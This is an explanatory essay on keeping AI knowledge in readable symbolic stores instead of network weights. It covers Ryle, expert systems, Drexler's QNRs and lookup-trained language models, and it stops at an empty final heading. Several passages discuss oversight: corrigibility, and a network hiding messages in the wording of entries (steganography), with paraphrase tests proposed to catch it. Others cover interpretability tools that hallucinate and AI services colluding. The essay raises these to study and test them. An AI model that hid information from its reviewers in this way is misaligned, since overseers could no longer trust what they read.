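# Separating Neural Skills from Symbolically Stored Facts and Procedures in AI Systems

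## Facts, procedures and skills, and where an AI system keeps them

Most AI systems in wide use today are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, which store everything the network learns, with facts such as the capital of Peru mixed in with skills such as finishing a rhyme. Under an old proposal, now back in favour, the network would keep only the skills, which are abilities to perform, such as recognising a face or catching a ball. Facts and procedures would go into a symbolic store, meaning a database, set of rules, file of instructions or piece of code that people can read and change.

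Suppose a household robot takes a cup of soup every evening from its owner's kitchen to a neighbour, Anna, at 3 Mill Lane. The job depends on a fact (her address), a procedure (fill the cup, put the lid on, cross the road, ring the bell, wait) and a skill (holding a full cup without crushing it or letting it slip). The owner could write down the address and the steps, but could write down little about how to grip the cup, despite being very good at it.

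### Knowing that and knowing how

Philosophers worked on this difference before engineers did. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something. He attacked the view that knowing how is only a kind of knowing that, which he called the "intellectualist legend". His most famous argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out step by step, is that this view leads to an infinite regress. If people had to consider some truth about an act before they could do it intelligently, they would also have to consider that truth intelligently, since considering a truth is itself something people do well or badly. That would require considering a further truth, and so on without end, so nobody would ever act.

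The philosopher Carl Ginet had a good reply, which is that the regress never starts if people can use a fact without stopping to consider it. For example, a person leaving a room uses her knowledge that turning the knob and pushing will open the door, without saying this to herself.

Ryle's other main argument, which is harder to refute, is that telling someone a fact can give them knowledge of it, but telling them how to do something does not give them the skill. If Mark tells John that Turin is in northern Italy, John knows it from then on. But suppose a swimming instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes it and now knows a true proposition about how to swim, but still can't swim.

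Modern defenders of the intellectualist view answer that the real swimmer does know a proposition, but in a distinctively practical way. Critics find this obscure, and Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify it by comparison with computer programs, which break a task down into the smallest operations the machine can execute. On her account, a person with a practical grasp of a task has instructions of that kind, each of which she can already carry out. Whether or not this helps settle the philosophical dispute, it matters to anyone building a robot, because instructions must eventually reach operations that the system simply performs. For example, a robot can use the instruction "Close the fingers around the cup" only if it can already do so.

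The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for the soup owner's problem. *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* recounts that he started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". Two of his examples were recognising a familiar face and riding a bicycle.

Skills can still depend on facts. In *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, Stanley and Krakauer (2013) distinguish two components of motor skill. They grant that the first, motor acuity, may need no factual knowledge. This is the precision with which a person carries out a chosen movement. The second is choosing the right movement, which they argue does need factual knowledge, starting with knowledge of what to do to begin. Even the amnesiac patient whose case made skill look independent of facts needed fresh instructions before he could attempt his task. Other philosophers dispute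 how much follows from this. The point seems hard to avoid for the robot, because a sensible grip depends on whether the soup is hot and whether the cup is paper or china, so a designer who leaves the grip in the network probably leaves some facts there too.

### Two senses of "procedural"

Ryle wrote that "truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated", yet a robot's procedure can fit on a slip of paper. The two seem to conflict because "procedure" has two meanings. In the first sense, procedural knowledge consists of steps that somebody can write down. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* quotes a paper by Bruce Kogut and Udo Zander that describes it as statements about a process, such as a method for keeping inventory low. In the second sense, procedural knowledge is whatever someone shows when exercising a skill, and there may be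 nothing to write down. The same entry traces the contrast between procedural and declarative knowledge (what people can state as facts) to discussions of artificial intelligence. It also points to a psychology article that uses "procedural" in both ways on a single page.

Psychologists who study memory tend to mean the ability. *A Cognitive Perspective on Knowledge How* quotes a definition in which declarative memory covers what a person can bring to mind as a proposition or an image, while non-declarative memory includes motor, perceptual and cognitive skills.

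Developers of AI agents add to the confusion because they often call a file of instructions for an agent a "skill". An agent here is a language model, a network trained to continue text, that runs in a loop and can use tools such as a web browser or a robot arm. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of such systems, also uses "skill" to mean a reusable package of procedures, best practices and operating guidance. By the standard of the soup robot, such a file is a procedure, and the skill is whatever enables the model to follow it.

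A procedure does not have to be written down, either. If engineers train the robot on recordings of people delivering soup, it may fill the cup before fitting the lid every time, even though it contains no list of steps. A planning program could also work out the order afresh each evening from a map of the street and a description of what each movement does. An observer who watched only the deliveries could not tell these robots from one that reads its steps from a file, but they differ in what the owner would have to change to have the lid fitted at a later step.

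### What the weights hold

A neural network consists of simple units that pass numbers to one another along connections. Each connection multiplies the number it carries by its weight, and each unit adds up what reaches it. During training, a program compares the network's output with the right answer and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. The network's knowledge is therefore in the strengths of its connections, as Thomas and McClelland (2025) state in *Connectionist Models of Cognition*. In a model that James McClelland and David Rumelhart described in 1985, each event leaves a trace by changing the weights, and the traces of different events overlap in the same weights.

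Two weights are enough to see the effect. Let the robot's network produce a single number, a house number in Mill Lane, from two inputs:

house number = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Let the inputs (1, 1) stand for Anna and (1, −1) for another neighbour, Ben. With w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, the model gives the correct house numbers, 2 + 1 = 3 for Anna and 2 − 1 = 1 for Ben. Neither weight alone stores Anna's address, because both outputs depend on both weights. Now Anna moves to number 5. Raising w₁ to 4 gives the correct output for her, 4 + 1 = 5, but also changes Ben's from 1 to 3. Setting w₁ to 3 and w₂ to 2 corrects Anna's address and keeps Ben's the same, but finding these weights requires knowing Ben's address.

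*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses earlier measurements to estimate that language models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of knowledge per weight. By that estimate, a model with 8 billion weights has room for two to four gigabytes. The lower figure comes from experiments with synthetic facts, so it indicates how much could fit rather than what a particular model contains.

Researchers disagree about how precisely a fact can be located in a language model. Each of the model's stacked layers has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) reviews studies that probed and edited models and takes them as strong evidence that facts reside in the feed-forward parts. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*,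 find facts harder to pin down. They gave 2,000 prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" to LLaMA 3.1 and Qwen3, each with 8 billion weights. In selected layers, they replaced the internal values at Merkel's name with values from a run about somebody else, such as Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the original values in those layers.

Most answers depended on a chain of several layers, averaging about six in LLaMA and eight in Qwen, counting the initial encoding of the name. The chain often had gaps. In 80.1% of cases for LLaMA and 82.7% for Qwen, the researchers found a different chain that also produced the right answer. They call the view that facts sit in specific feed-forward layers "simplistic and misleading".

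The two positions are closer than they sound, because the feed-forward parts of several layers could each contribute a share of one fact. Hochman and colleagues also concede that they do not know whether the models normally use the alternative chains, which might be leftovers from training. But the possibility of a second route is a problem for anyone who wants to correct a fact, because blocking one route may leave the other open.

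### What a symbolic store holds

Symbols avoid the problem with Ben because each entry stands for one thing. *Entropy, Computing and Rationality* (Pineda, 2020) follows the neural-network researcher Geoffrey Hinton in calling this a local representation, in which one unit of form goes with one unit of meaning. In a distributed representation the relation is many-to-many, as with the two weights and the two addresses. A symbolic store can take several forms, and a real system may mix them.

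| Form | What the soup robot's store might contain |
|---|---|
| Triple (entity, relation, value) | (Anna, address, 3 Mill Lane) |
| Rule | If the soup is very hot, then use the cup with a handle |
| Written instruction | Ring once and wait a full minute, because Anna walks slowly |
| Code | A short program that calls `fill_cup`, `fit_lid` and `go_to(address)` in that order |

When Anna moves, the owner changes one line, and Ben's line stays as it was. But the store does nothing by itself. Ryle illustrated this point with a story adapted from Lewis Carroll. A student accepts the premises of an argument but cannot see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds the premise that if the others are true, so is the conclusion. The student accepts that too but still cannot see that the conclusion follows, and no further premise of the same kind will help. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of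 inference means being able to perform an operation, not having one more piece of information. Similarly, a triple has no effect until some program or network looks up Anna's address at the right moment and turns it into a walk across the road. The name `fill_cup` in the code also does nothing by itself, and refers either to more code or, eventually, to a trained network.

### Inspecting, editing and controlling

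People who favour symbolic stores often promise more control over AI, but they tend to conflate distinct claims in that promise. We can use the robot example to test each claim.

- To inspect a system is to find out what it holds. Can a person tell, before the robot sets off, which address it has for Anna?
- To edit a system is to replace something it holds with something the editor has chosen. Can a person change number 3 to number 5 and leave Ben's address alone?
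- To control a system is to determine what it does. Does the soup arrive at number 5?

A robot can pass the tests for inspecting and editing but fail the one for control. Its store may list number 5 while its network, after hundreds of practice trips to number 3, still steers it to number 3. Nobody can read the robot's grip, but the owner can control it by capping the force in the fingers or switching the robot off. Engineers can also change the grip without reading it, by training the network on new recordings and then counting the cups it breaks.

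Inspecting a system has to mean understanding what it holds, because access to its weights is not enough. Anyone can print out the weights of an open model. If there are only two, a reader who can add will find Anna's address in them, but a reader will learn almost nothing from a complete printout of eight billion.

### Why expert systems stalled, and why the idea returned

Expert systems were computer scientists' first large-scale attempt to sell knowledge stored as symbols. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, use the term for programs that apply substantial knowledge of a specific field to a problem. Typically, a knowledge engineer interviewed a human specialist and wrote down the answers as if-then rules, which people could read and change. The hard part was getting enough rules into the machine. A program that performed well needed both the general principles of its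 field and the particular ones that separate experts from novices. Encoding them took months or years, and the work started again for each new field.

Enthusiasm for rule-based AI in the mid-1980s far exceeded what it could do. A leading AI conference in Los Angeles drew more than 7,500 people in 1985, and the following year Bobrow and colleagues warned of "unrealistic expectations" about the state of the art. Also in 1986, the organisers of a workshop on knowledge acquisition, which means getting knowledge out of experts and into programs, planned for some 40 specialists and received about 120 papers. The response suggests how much the field wanted an easier way to do this. Tacit knowledge added to the difficulty, because a radiologist who cannot say how she spots a tumour cannot dictate the rule. Rule-based designs survived in research, for instance in ACT-R and Soar, two programs that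 model human thinking, but most of the field moved to networks that learn from examples.

According to Zhou and colleagues, a neural network's weights tie together knowledge, procedure and policy (what a system does in response to what it observes). Correcting even one fact, such as the name of a country's head of state, therefore means retraining the model or intervening in it, which risks harming its other abilities. An auditor who wants to know why the model behaved as it did also has no separate parts to examine. Zhou and colleagues report that between 2022 and 2026 developers responded by moving material out of the weights, first into the text they give the model with each request and then into lasting files, databases and tools around it.

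By then the obstacle that had stopped expert systems was much smaller, because language models could write the entries. According to the review, agents increasingly distil general guidance from records of their own earlier runs instead of relying on documents prepared by people. After a week of wasted trips, a soup robot built this way could add "Anna is never home before six" to its own store without anyone having to interview an expert.

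## The case for keeping knowledge in symbols, and the main objections

The argument for symbolic stores is short enough to set out in full:

1. What an AI system does depends on the facts and procedures it has.
2. If those facts and procedures are in a symbolic store, people can read them.
3. People can also change them.
4. So people can see what the system is going to do, and correct it beforehand.

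Steps 1 to 3 can all be true of a robot that its owner can neither predict nor correct, such as the one that still walks to number 3 when its store lists number 5. The conclusion also requires completeness, meaning that the knowledge driving the robot's behaviour is only in the store.

A complete store is little help if the robot applies an entry in a different sense from the one its owner meant. Suppose the owner writes "Deliver only if the soup is hot", meaning hot enough to enjoy, but the robot's network learned in training to treat anything warmer than the kitchen as "hot". The robot then brings Anna lukewarm soup even though it consulted the right entry and followed it. The argument therefore also requires faithfulness, which means that the system uses an entry in the sense in which a person reads it.

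Correction requires precise editing, which changes a fact and what follows from it, and nothing else. When Anna's address changes, the robot's route should change too, and so should its answer when asked who lives at number 5. Ben's address should stay the same. Editing a symbolic store reliably leaves unrelated facts unchanged, but it can fail to update facts that were derived from the old one. For example, the robot may have worked out last month that Anna lives next to the postbox and saved this as a separate entry, which is now false.

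The last condition is reviewability, which means that people, with whatever tools they have, must be able to check the store at its real size. The owner can read the entries for Mill Lane in one sitting, but a company with robots in thousands of towns might have a billion entries. At ten seconds each, one person working ordinary hours would need about 1,400 years to read them.

Even if all four conditions hold, the conclusion covers only behaviour that depends on facts and procedures. The owner would know where the soup is going and the steps for getting it there, but not whether it will spill, because that depends on the grip, which the network still controls.

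### Drexler's graphs of learned vectors

The engineer K. Eric Drexler made the fullest version of this case in *Language for Intelligent Machines* (2021), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that competent machines must be literate, meaning that they should be able to learn by reading and write down things worth keeping. He thought human language was a poor medium for this and proposed "quasilinguistic neural representations", or QNRs.

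A QNR is a graph, a set of nodes joined by links. Each node carries a vector, a list of numbers that a neural network has learned to use to represent something. The triple (Anna, address, 3 Mill Lane) is a tiny graph with two nodes and a labelled link, but its nodes are only names. If a vector replaces Anna's name, the node can also represent what she looks like. Drexler uses faces as an example because the difference between two similar faces is hard to describe in words, but a vector of roughly a hundred numbers can represent it.

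Drexler argues that QNRs can express more than any human language. Their vectors can stand for words as well as things that have no word, and their graphs can represent the grammar of a sentence as well as structures that no sentence has. His full report, *QNRs* (2021), adds that vectors suit neural networks better than words do, because networks learn through small adjustments. No small adjustment turns the word "cup" into "mug", but training can move one vector gradually towards another.

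A system would search such a store by closeness of meaning. Suppose the soup robot's network represents "something to drink soup from" as (0.6, 0.8), and the store holds a mug at (0.8, 0.6) and a plate at (1, 0). Multiplying matching numbers and adding the results gives each object a score:

mug: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96

plate: 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.60

The robot picks the mug, although nobody wrote down that people can drink soup from mugs. Real vectors are much longer, from about a hundred numbers to more than a thousand.

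In *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research* (2022), Drexler expects networks to keep common sense and heavily used skills, while detailed knowledge moves to external stores. He notes that large language models have memorised the first 824 digits of pi, and finds it implausible that training a trillion-weight network is the best way to record the 824th digit.

### What people could read and correct

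Drexler claims that people could understand QNRs better than ordinary networks. He expects a node, or a small group of nodes, to stand for a distinct thing, partly because the graph format would push training that way. Some entries might follow human language so closely that a program could translate them into English with only some loss. People could grasp the subject of others at least in outline, from a diagram or a demonstration. In what he calls the "worst plausible case", people could recognise the topic of an entry ("stars, not molecules; humans, not trees") but would not understand most of its content.

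He also claims that QNRs would support corrigibility, meaning that an AI system does not interfere when people try to correct it. If separate ideas have separate representations, correcting a system could be something like editing a list of statements. Many systems could also share one store, so people could revise what all of them rely on without altering each system's own experience or rewards. Drexler's later essay *Large Knowledge Models* (2025) adds that each entry would be a distinct data object. People could add, remove or update entries without retraining anything, and could attach sources to them. The system could also record how it derived one entry from another. This would help with the postbox problem, because a program could trace every conclusion that depended on Anna's old address.

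The worst case weakens the argument more than Drexler suggests, because it largely removes step 2. Separate storage makes it easy to remove an entry, but people have to understand an entry to correct it. An inspector might make the useful discovery that a robot's store holds ten thousand nodes about Anna, and could delete them all, but could not change her house number from 3 to 5 without knowing which numbers encode it. Similarly, an engineer could change the mug's vector to (0.6, 0.8) to make it a perfect match for the robot's request, without knowing what else the change implied about the mug.

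Another network could translate the vectors into words, but readers would then have to rely on the translator. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum essay about tools that do this for a network's internal vectors, argues that such a tool can hallucinate the thoughts it is supposed to reveal, and that nobody can trace which part of a vector produced which part of the explanation. In a later forum comment, Drexler agreed that even messages in human language may not be understandable to humans. He thought machine explanations were worth pursuing but "unwise to rely on".

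His fallback is to have people check plans. Models could exchange unreadable material while they develop and test a plan, as long as the final version specifies concrete actions and includes an explanation that holds up under scrutiny. This seems sensible, but it is a different safeguard from a readable store. A reviewer who does not know that Anna has moved will approve "Take the soup to 3 Mill Lane" because the plan is clear.

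### "Conservation of computation"

A commenter on Drexler's 2022 article raised an objection about completeness and called it "conservation of computation". A learning system that is free to develop any representation of the world that works will probably develop a messy one, in which complicated operations connect the parts and have side effects on the rest of the system. Suppose a second system has to keep its knowledge in simple graphs of pieces that people understand, and can still do everything the first one can. The messy processing was useful, so it presumably still happens in whatever part of the second system the designers left unconstrained. The commenter expected this to get worse as AI improves, because training is a search for whatever works, and designers who want to keep it away from unreadable solutions are working against an ever stronger search.

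*Limits to Legibility* describes a system with this kind of split. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, combines a search through possible moves with a neural network that estimates how promising each position is. The search is easy to read because it is a series of board positions. The network's estimates draw on a huge number of past games, and nobody can say how a particular estimate depends on particular games. A person could therefore follow part of AlphaGo's reasoning, but "not the most important part".

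The objection is strong for knowledge of this kind, but much weaker for plain facts. Moving Anna's and Ben's addresses from the earlier two-weight network into a table makes both readable and leaves nothing unreadable to put elsewhere. The addresses were hard to read only because of how the network stored them. "Conservation" is therefore too strong a word, since a system can contain less unreadable processing and be equally capable. It needs only as much as its task requires, which may be very little for addresses and a lot for judging Go positions or gripping a cup.

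A fact that could be kept entirely in the store may still end up in the weights as well, because ordinary training rewards correct outputs, whatever their source. If the robot often needs Anna's address, adjusting the weights to produce it directly may reduce errors as much as learning to look it up, and nothing in the training discourages doing both. Designers who want such facts kept only in the store therefore have to change the training or limit what the network can hold.

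### Many specialised systems

Drexler replied that he did not understand what the commenter meant by "conservation of computation", but that the distribution of learning, information and capacity across a system affects where knowledge ends up. He imagined many specialised systems drawing on one large shared store, and rejected the idea of a single agent with one powerful search behind it. Driving, cleaning houses and managing factories are different skills, and learning any of them teaches a system very little about quantum physics. Each specialised system would have enough resources for its own task, but not orders of magnitude more, and would send harder problems to a more powerful service.

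Suppose a small network for controlling the soup robot has a million weights and can store 2 to 4 bits per weight, an estimate for language models that may not apply to it. The network could then hold at most 250 to 500 kilobytes, or 12,500 to 25,000 addresses at 20 bytes each, even if it stored nothing else. That is too little for the directory of a large city but more than enough for Mill Lane. Limited capacity therefore makes it hard for a network to duplicate a large body of knowledge undetected, but it does not prevent the network from memorising a few facts, most likely the ones the system uses most.

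The assumption that specialised systems would be small also looks wrong now. Drexler's earlier report described advanced AI as a collection of services. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argues that the report neglected foundation models, which are large, broadly trained networks that developers adapt to many tasks. The essay's author had understood the report to mean that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task. A household robot that runs on a foundation model has far more capacity than it needs to carry soup, and its weights already contain a great deal of knowledge.

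The AI risk researcher Nate Soares made a related objection, which Drexler quotes in another comment. Soares expects that an AI split into services will either lack what matters about intelligence or have so much of it in one service that the whole safety problem reappears there. Drexler answered that he had never assumed that the parts' intelligence was limited, and that his argument was about how easily designers could prevent them from colluding. He may be right about collusion, but his answer doesn't address what each part knows.

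Drexler does not really claim that the shared store would be complete. He told the commenter that local knowledge inside each system would complement it. In a footnote to *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research*, he adds that a system can "rely on a store" without constantly consulting it, because a network can learn the store's contents for everyday use. This is practical because looking everything up takes time, but editing the store does not change what the network has learned until someone retrains it. Drexler's reply gives good reasons to expect a shared store to be useful, but it does not show that people who have read the store know what the systems that use it will do.

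### The bitter lesson

The other main objection concerns performance. In his well-known essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019) argues that the biggest lesson of 70 years of AI research is that general methods that exploit computing power win in the end, "by a large margin". He says researchers keep building human knowledge into their systems because it helps during a typical project, when they treat the available computing power as fixed, but over a slightly longer period computing becomes much cheaper and general methods overtake these systems.

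Sutton also argued that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents. He wanted them to build in only the methods that can discover those contents. The history of expert systems fits his account well.

Who writes an entry and where it is kept are separate questions, though, and Sutton's argument bears directly only on the first. A robot with no information about Anna cannot work out her address, however much computing power it has. It has to learn the address from somewhere, and his argument gives no direct reason to prefer storing it in weights afterward. Drexler agrees with Sutton about who should write the entries. He expects learned models to produce QNRs, with their form coming from training instead of human design, and much of their content from translating existing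 text. The volume of text is manageable. In 2021 Drexler noted that Google's translation service handled more than 30 trillion words a year, while OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had trained on about 300 billion. At that rate, the service could process all of GPT-3's training text in under four days.

The effort of writing entries did much to stall expert systems. It is no longer a good reason to reject symbolic stores, but the effort of checking entries is. LLMpedia is an encyclopedia that language models write from the knowledge in their weights, without looking anything up. Its article on K. Eric Drexler, written by Llama 3.3, carries a warning about possible hallucinations. The article describes him as a Stanford University researcher, whereas his QNR papers give his affiliation as Oxford. A reader can spot and fix a statement like that, which no one can easily do inside Llama's weights,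 but a model can write such statements far faster than people can check them.

Sutton's objection still has some force against the format, because requiring knowledge to be readable is itself a human constraint on how a system works, and a rival without it may perform better. The evidence so far does not suggest that an external store must hurt performance. Drexler cites a 2022 system from the AI company DeepMind that looked up passages in a huge collection of text and performed about as well as GPT-3 with one twenty-fifth as many weights. By the earlier estimate, its roughly 7 billion weights could still hold about 2 to 3.5 gigabytes of knowledge. The result therefore shows that a store can replace some weights, but not that the remaining weights lacked the facts in the store.

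Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, raises a newer version of the worry, aimed at people who hope to write a whole AI as clean, readable code. He thinks a fairly short program could be enough to start an intelligent system, but that the system would become very complicated as it learned. He cites Shane Legg's proof that any predictor able to learn all sequences up to a certain complexity must be about that complex itself. He also notes that fully compressed information looks like noise, because any visible pattern would allow further compression. If he is right, writing the learning code readably does not guarantee that people can read what the system learns.

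A commenter under the same essay posed a dilemma, using the fact that tyres are usually black. Writing every such fact into the program would make it horribly complicated, because the world is complicated. If the facts are left out, the program must learn them, and what it learns may be as hard to read as any neural network. For a symbolic store, the first half of the dilemma is a problem of reviewability, because moving knowledge out of the weights does not reduce the amount of it. But a long text can still be readable. Nobody can memorise a telephone directory, yet anyone can check a single number in it. Legg's result limits how simple a capable system can be, but it does not limit how much of the system people can look up. The compression point is more troubling for Drexler's vectors than for sentences, because the redundancy in sentences helps people read them.

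### Testing the four conditions

Most of this dispute is about what would happen in systems that people can build, so experiments could settle a good part of it. For the soup robot, the relevant observations might be these:

| Condition | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | After someone deletes Anna's address, the robot is no better at finding her than one that never had it | The robot still goes to her house, or answers questions that depend on the address |
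| Faithfulness | Readers can predict how a change to an entry will affect the robot | A change that readers consider important has no effect, or a harmless rewording has a large one |
| Precise editing | A new address for Anna changes the route and the answers that depend on it, and Ben still gets his post | The robot keeps using the old route, or starts taking Ben's post to Anna |
| Reviewability | Reviewers find most of the errors that a tester has planted in the full store, in the time they normally have | Reviewers find such errors in a sample of a hundred entries but miss them in the full store |

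A robot can pass the test for completeness while its weights still hold the address, if it has learned to say "I don't know" whenever a lookup returns nothing. Testers should therefore also ask indirectly, for example by asking which neighbours live within two doors of Anna. Hochman and colleagues found that a language model can often reach the same answer through different chains of layers, which is another reason not to rely on a single question. The comparison with a robot that never had the address also matters, because in a lane with four houses that robot will guess correctly a quarter of the time.

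Rewording entries is a particularly useful test of faithfulness because it could expose hidden messages. If engineers train a network both to write entries and to use them, it may come to encode information in details that a reader ignores, such as the choice between "cup" and "mug". This would be an example of the commenter's conservation of computation within the store, since readable sentences would carry unreadable content. Drexler mentions this possibility, which he calls steganography (hiding one message inside another), and leaves open how to train against it. Testers could have someone else rewrite every entry in different words with the same meaning. If the robot then performs much worse, the original wording probably carried information that readers missed, although clumsy rewriting could have the same effect.

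How easily people can review the store depends on what they want to check. No one could read a billion entries, but a single delivery may use only five, and the robot could list these before it sets off. The owner could then check them quickly, however large the store was. The list would omit any address the robot had memorised in its weights, so the owner could rely on it only if the store was also complete.

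## Language models trained to look facts up

One way to keep facts out of the weights is to change what training rewards. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch on Wikipedia text that already contained database lookups. They did not score the models on the answers that the lookups returned, which removed most of the reward for memorising facts. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) published the work as *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. The word "Limited" suits the network, because the method tries to restrict its memory for facts.

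### Marking the facts

To write "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769," a writer needs the date and some general knowledge, such as that people have a date of birth and that biographies usually give it near the start. A network can reuse the general knowledge for millions of people, but the date is useful for almost nothing except questions about Napoleon. The researchers therefore wanted the network to learn the general knowledge and leave the date in a triple, (Napoleon, Birth Date, August 15, 1769).

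Wikipedia has too many such facts to mark by hand, so the researchers trained a smaller model to do it, using annotations from a larger one. OpenAI's GPT-4o first marked the facts in a small set of passages. GPT-4o processed each passage whole, so some of its lookups depended on later text that a model writing from left to right would not yet have. To find these lookups, the researchers briefly trained a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights to predict GPT-4o's lookups, and threw out the tenth that it predicted worst. They then trained another copy of Llama on the remaining examples and ran it over the whole corpus of about 3 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. This annotator is smaller than GPT-4o but has about 20 times as many weights as the largest model it prepared text for.

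The result was a database of 54.6 million triples, covering 9.5 million entities and 8.5 million relations. The number of relations is surprisingly high, since a person designing such a database would want only one for dates of birth. The annotator made up relation names as it went along, so the database probably has many names for the same relation. Two of the trained models later looked up the same footballer's team, one under "Team" and the other under "Current Team".

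### Leaving the answer out of the loss

After annotation, the Napoleon sentence contains a lookup just before the date, and the date appears twice. The pieces come in this order:

| Piece of text | Does it count in training? | What supplies it when the model runs |
|---|---|---|
| "Napoleon was born on" | Yes | The model |
| A marker that opens a lookup | Yes | The model |
| "Napoleon" and "Birth Date", with a separator between them and a marker that requests the value | Yes | The model |
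| "August 15, 1769" | No | The database |
| A marker that closes the lookup | No | The program that runs the lookup |
| "August 15, 1769" | Yes | The model, which can copy it |

The loss, which is the penalty that training reduces, is a sum over all the tokens that the model predicts:

L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave it after reading the earlier tokens. The factor mₜ is always 1 in ordinary training, but Zhao and colleagues set it to 0 for the returned value and the closing marker.

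For simplicity, suppose the date is a single token. A model that has not memorised Napoleon's birthday might give the right date a probability of 0.001. In ordinary training, this adds −log 0.001, or about 6.9, to the loss, and the resulting adjustment makes the date slightly more likely next time. After enough repetitions, the weights contain the date. With the switch at 0, the returned date adds nothing to the loss and causes no adjustment. The date does count when it appears a second time, but the model can then copy it from a few tokens back. If it does so with probability 0.99, the loss is only about 0.01, so memorising the date would gain it very little. Training instead rewards the model for recognising when a sentence needs a fact and for writing the right request.

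### From question to answer

When a user asks for Napoleon's date of birth, the model begins "Napoleon was born on" and then produces the marker that opens a lookup, followed by "Napoleon" and "Birth Date". A separate program then pauses the model and searches the database. It turns the request into a vector and compares it with vectors for the stored entries, using the same kind of score that matched the soup robot's request to a mug. The wording doesn't have to match exactly, so a request for "Date of Birth" can find an entry under "Birth Date".

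If no entry scores at least 0.6, the program returns "unknown". Otherwise it inserts the stored value and closes the lookup, and the model continues with "August 15, 1769." Another program can then remove the lookup, leaving the user with an ordinary sentence.

### How much more accurate the answers are

The most informative comparison is with a model of the same design and size trained on the same text without lookups. For the largest pair, with 382 million weights each, lookups raised FactScore from 14.0 to 31.9. FactScore is the percentage of separate claims in a model's biographies of real people that a trusted source supports. The two models made about the same number of claims per biography, so the improvement did not come from saying less. About two thirds of the lookup model's claims were still unsupported, even though the researchers helped it by raising the probability of the lookup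 markers during this test.

The gain was smaller on T-REx, in which a model completes a statement such as "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian …", where the answer is "actor". The score rose from 52.0 to 58.1 when the right word could be any of the model's first five guesses, but only from 34.5 to 34.6 when it had to be the first.

The models with lookups were also better at predicting text. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, fell by an average of 1.98 points across four models when they wrote their own requests. Zhao and colleagues conclude that learning to look up specific facts is easier than memorising them. The result makes the models look a little better than they are, because the researchers fixed where lookups happened and the models only had to write the requests. On five tests of general language understanding, the two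 382-million-weight models averaged 37.8 with lookups and 37.7 without. This is weak evidence that lookups do not harm general understanding, because random guessing scores 30.7 and models this small had little ability to lose.

Zhao and colleagues also emphasise that their model comes close to Llama 2, which has 7 billion weights, no database and a FactScore of 34.0. By the earlier estimate of 2 to 4 bits per weight, the small network can hold about 95 to 190 megabytes of knowledge, and Llama 2 about 2 to 3.5 gigabytes. The small network's database adds about 2.2 gigabytes if each triple takes 40 bytes. The two systems can therefore store similar amounts of knowledge, but most of the smaller system's storage holds facts from Wikipedia, which is also the source FactScore uses to check biographies. The result shows that a database can replace several billion weights on a test of facts, but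 it isn't evidence that a small network can match a large one at anything else.

### A query made of numbers

Writing out each request takes time and forces the model to express what it needs as a name and a relation. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) removed this step. When the model needs a fact, it produces a single marker. At that position, the network has a hidden state, a list of numbers summarising the text so far, which it would normally use to predict the next token. Co-LMLM uses this hidden state as the query. The store returns ordinary text, such as "August 15, 1769", and the model continues from there.

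The training text again needs annotation. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro annotated 60,000 documents, and two smaller models learned from these to process the rest. The first marks each fact, and the second writes a question that the fact answers, such as "When was Napoleon born?" The second also rewords the answer, so that "21 May 1925" might become "May 21, 1925". Training on reworded answers teaches the language model to fit a returned fact into its own sentence.

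The loss has two terms. The first is the familiar penalty for bad predictions:

L₁ = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over every position t outside M

M contains the positions of the returned text and the closing marker, so leaving those positions out has the same effect as setting the switch to 0.

The second term trains the hidden states to work as queries. Let fᵢ be the hidden state at the marker for fact i, and qᵢ the hidden state that the same network produces after reading the question about that fact, with both vectors scaled to length 1. The score fᵢ·qᵢ works as it did for the mug. Training compares it with the scores for all the other questions in the same batch of B facts:

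ℓᵢ = log [ exp(fᵢ·qᵢ / τ) / Σₖ exp(fᵢ·qₖ / τ) ]

The fraction is close to 1 when the marker matches its own question much better than any other. The constant τ is 0.07, which magnifies small differences between scores. A second quantity, ℓ′ᵢ, does the same in the other direction, starting from the question and comparing all the markers. The complete loss is

L₂ = −(1/2B) Σ (ℓᵢ + ℓ′ᵢ)

L = L₁ + 0.25 L₂

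Suppose a batch has only two questions, "When was Napoleon born?" and "Where was Napoleon born?" The marker after "Napoleon was born on" scores 0.80 with the first and 0.70 with the second. Dividing by 0.07 and taking exponentials makes the first score about 4.2 times as large as the second, so its fraction of the total is 0.81 and the penalty is 0.21. If training moves the scores to 0.90 and 0.50, the penalty drops to 0.003. The hidden state now separates the date from the place, even though training included no explicit definition of either.

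The questions are only for training. To build the store, the researchers ran the finished model over the corpus and saved the hidden state at every marker, along with the original words of the fact. Wikipedia produced about 240 million entries, and adding a large collection of educational web pages brought the total to 2.2 billion.

### What readers lose

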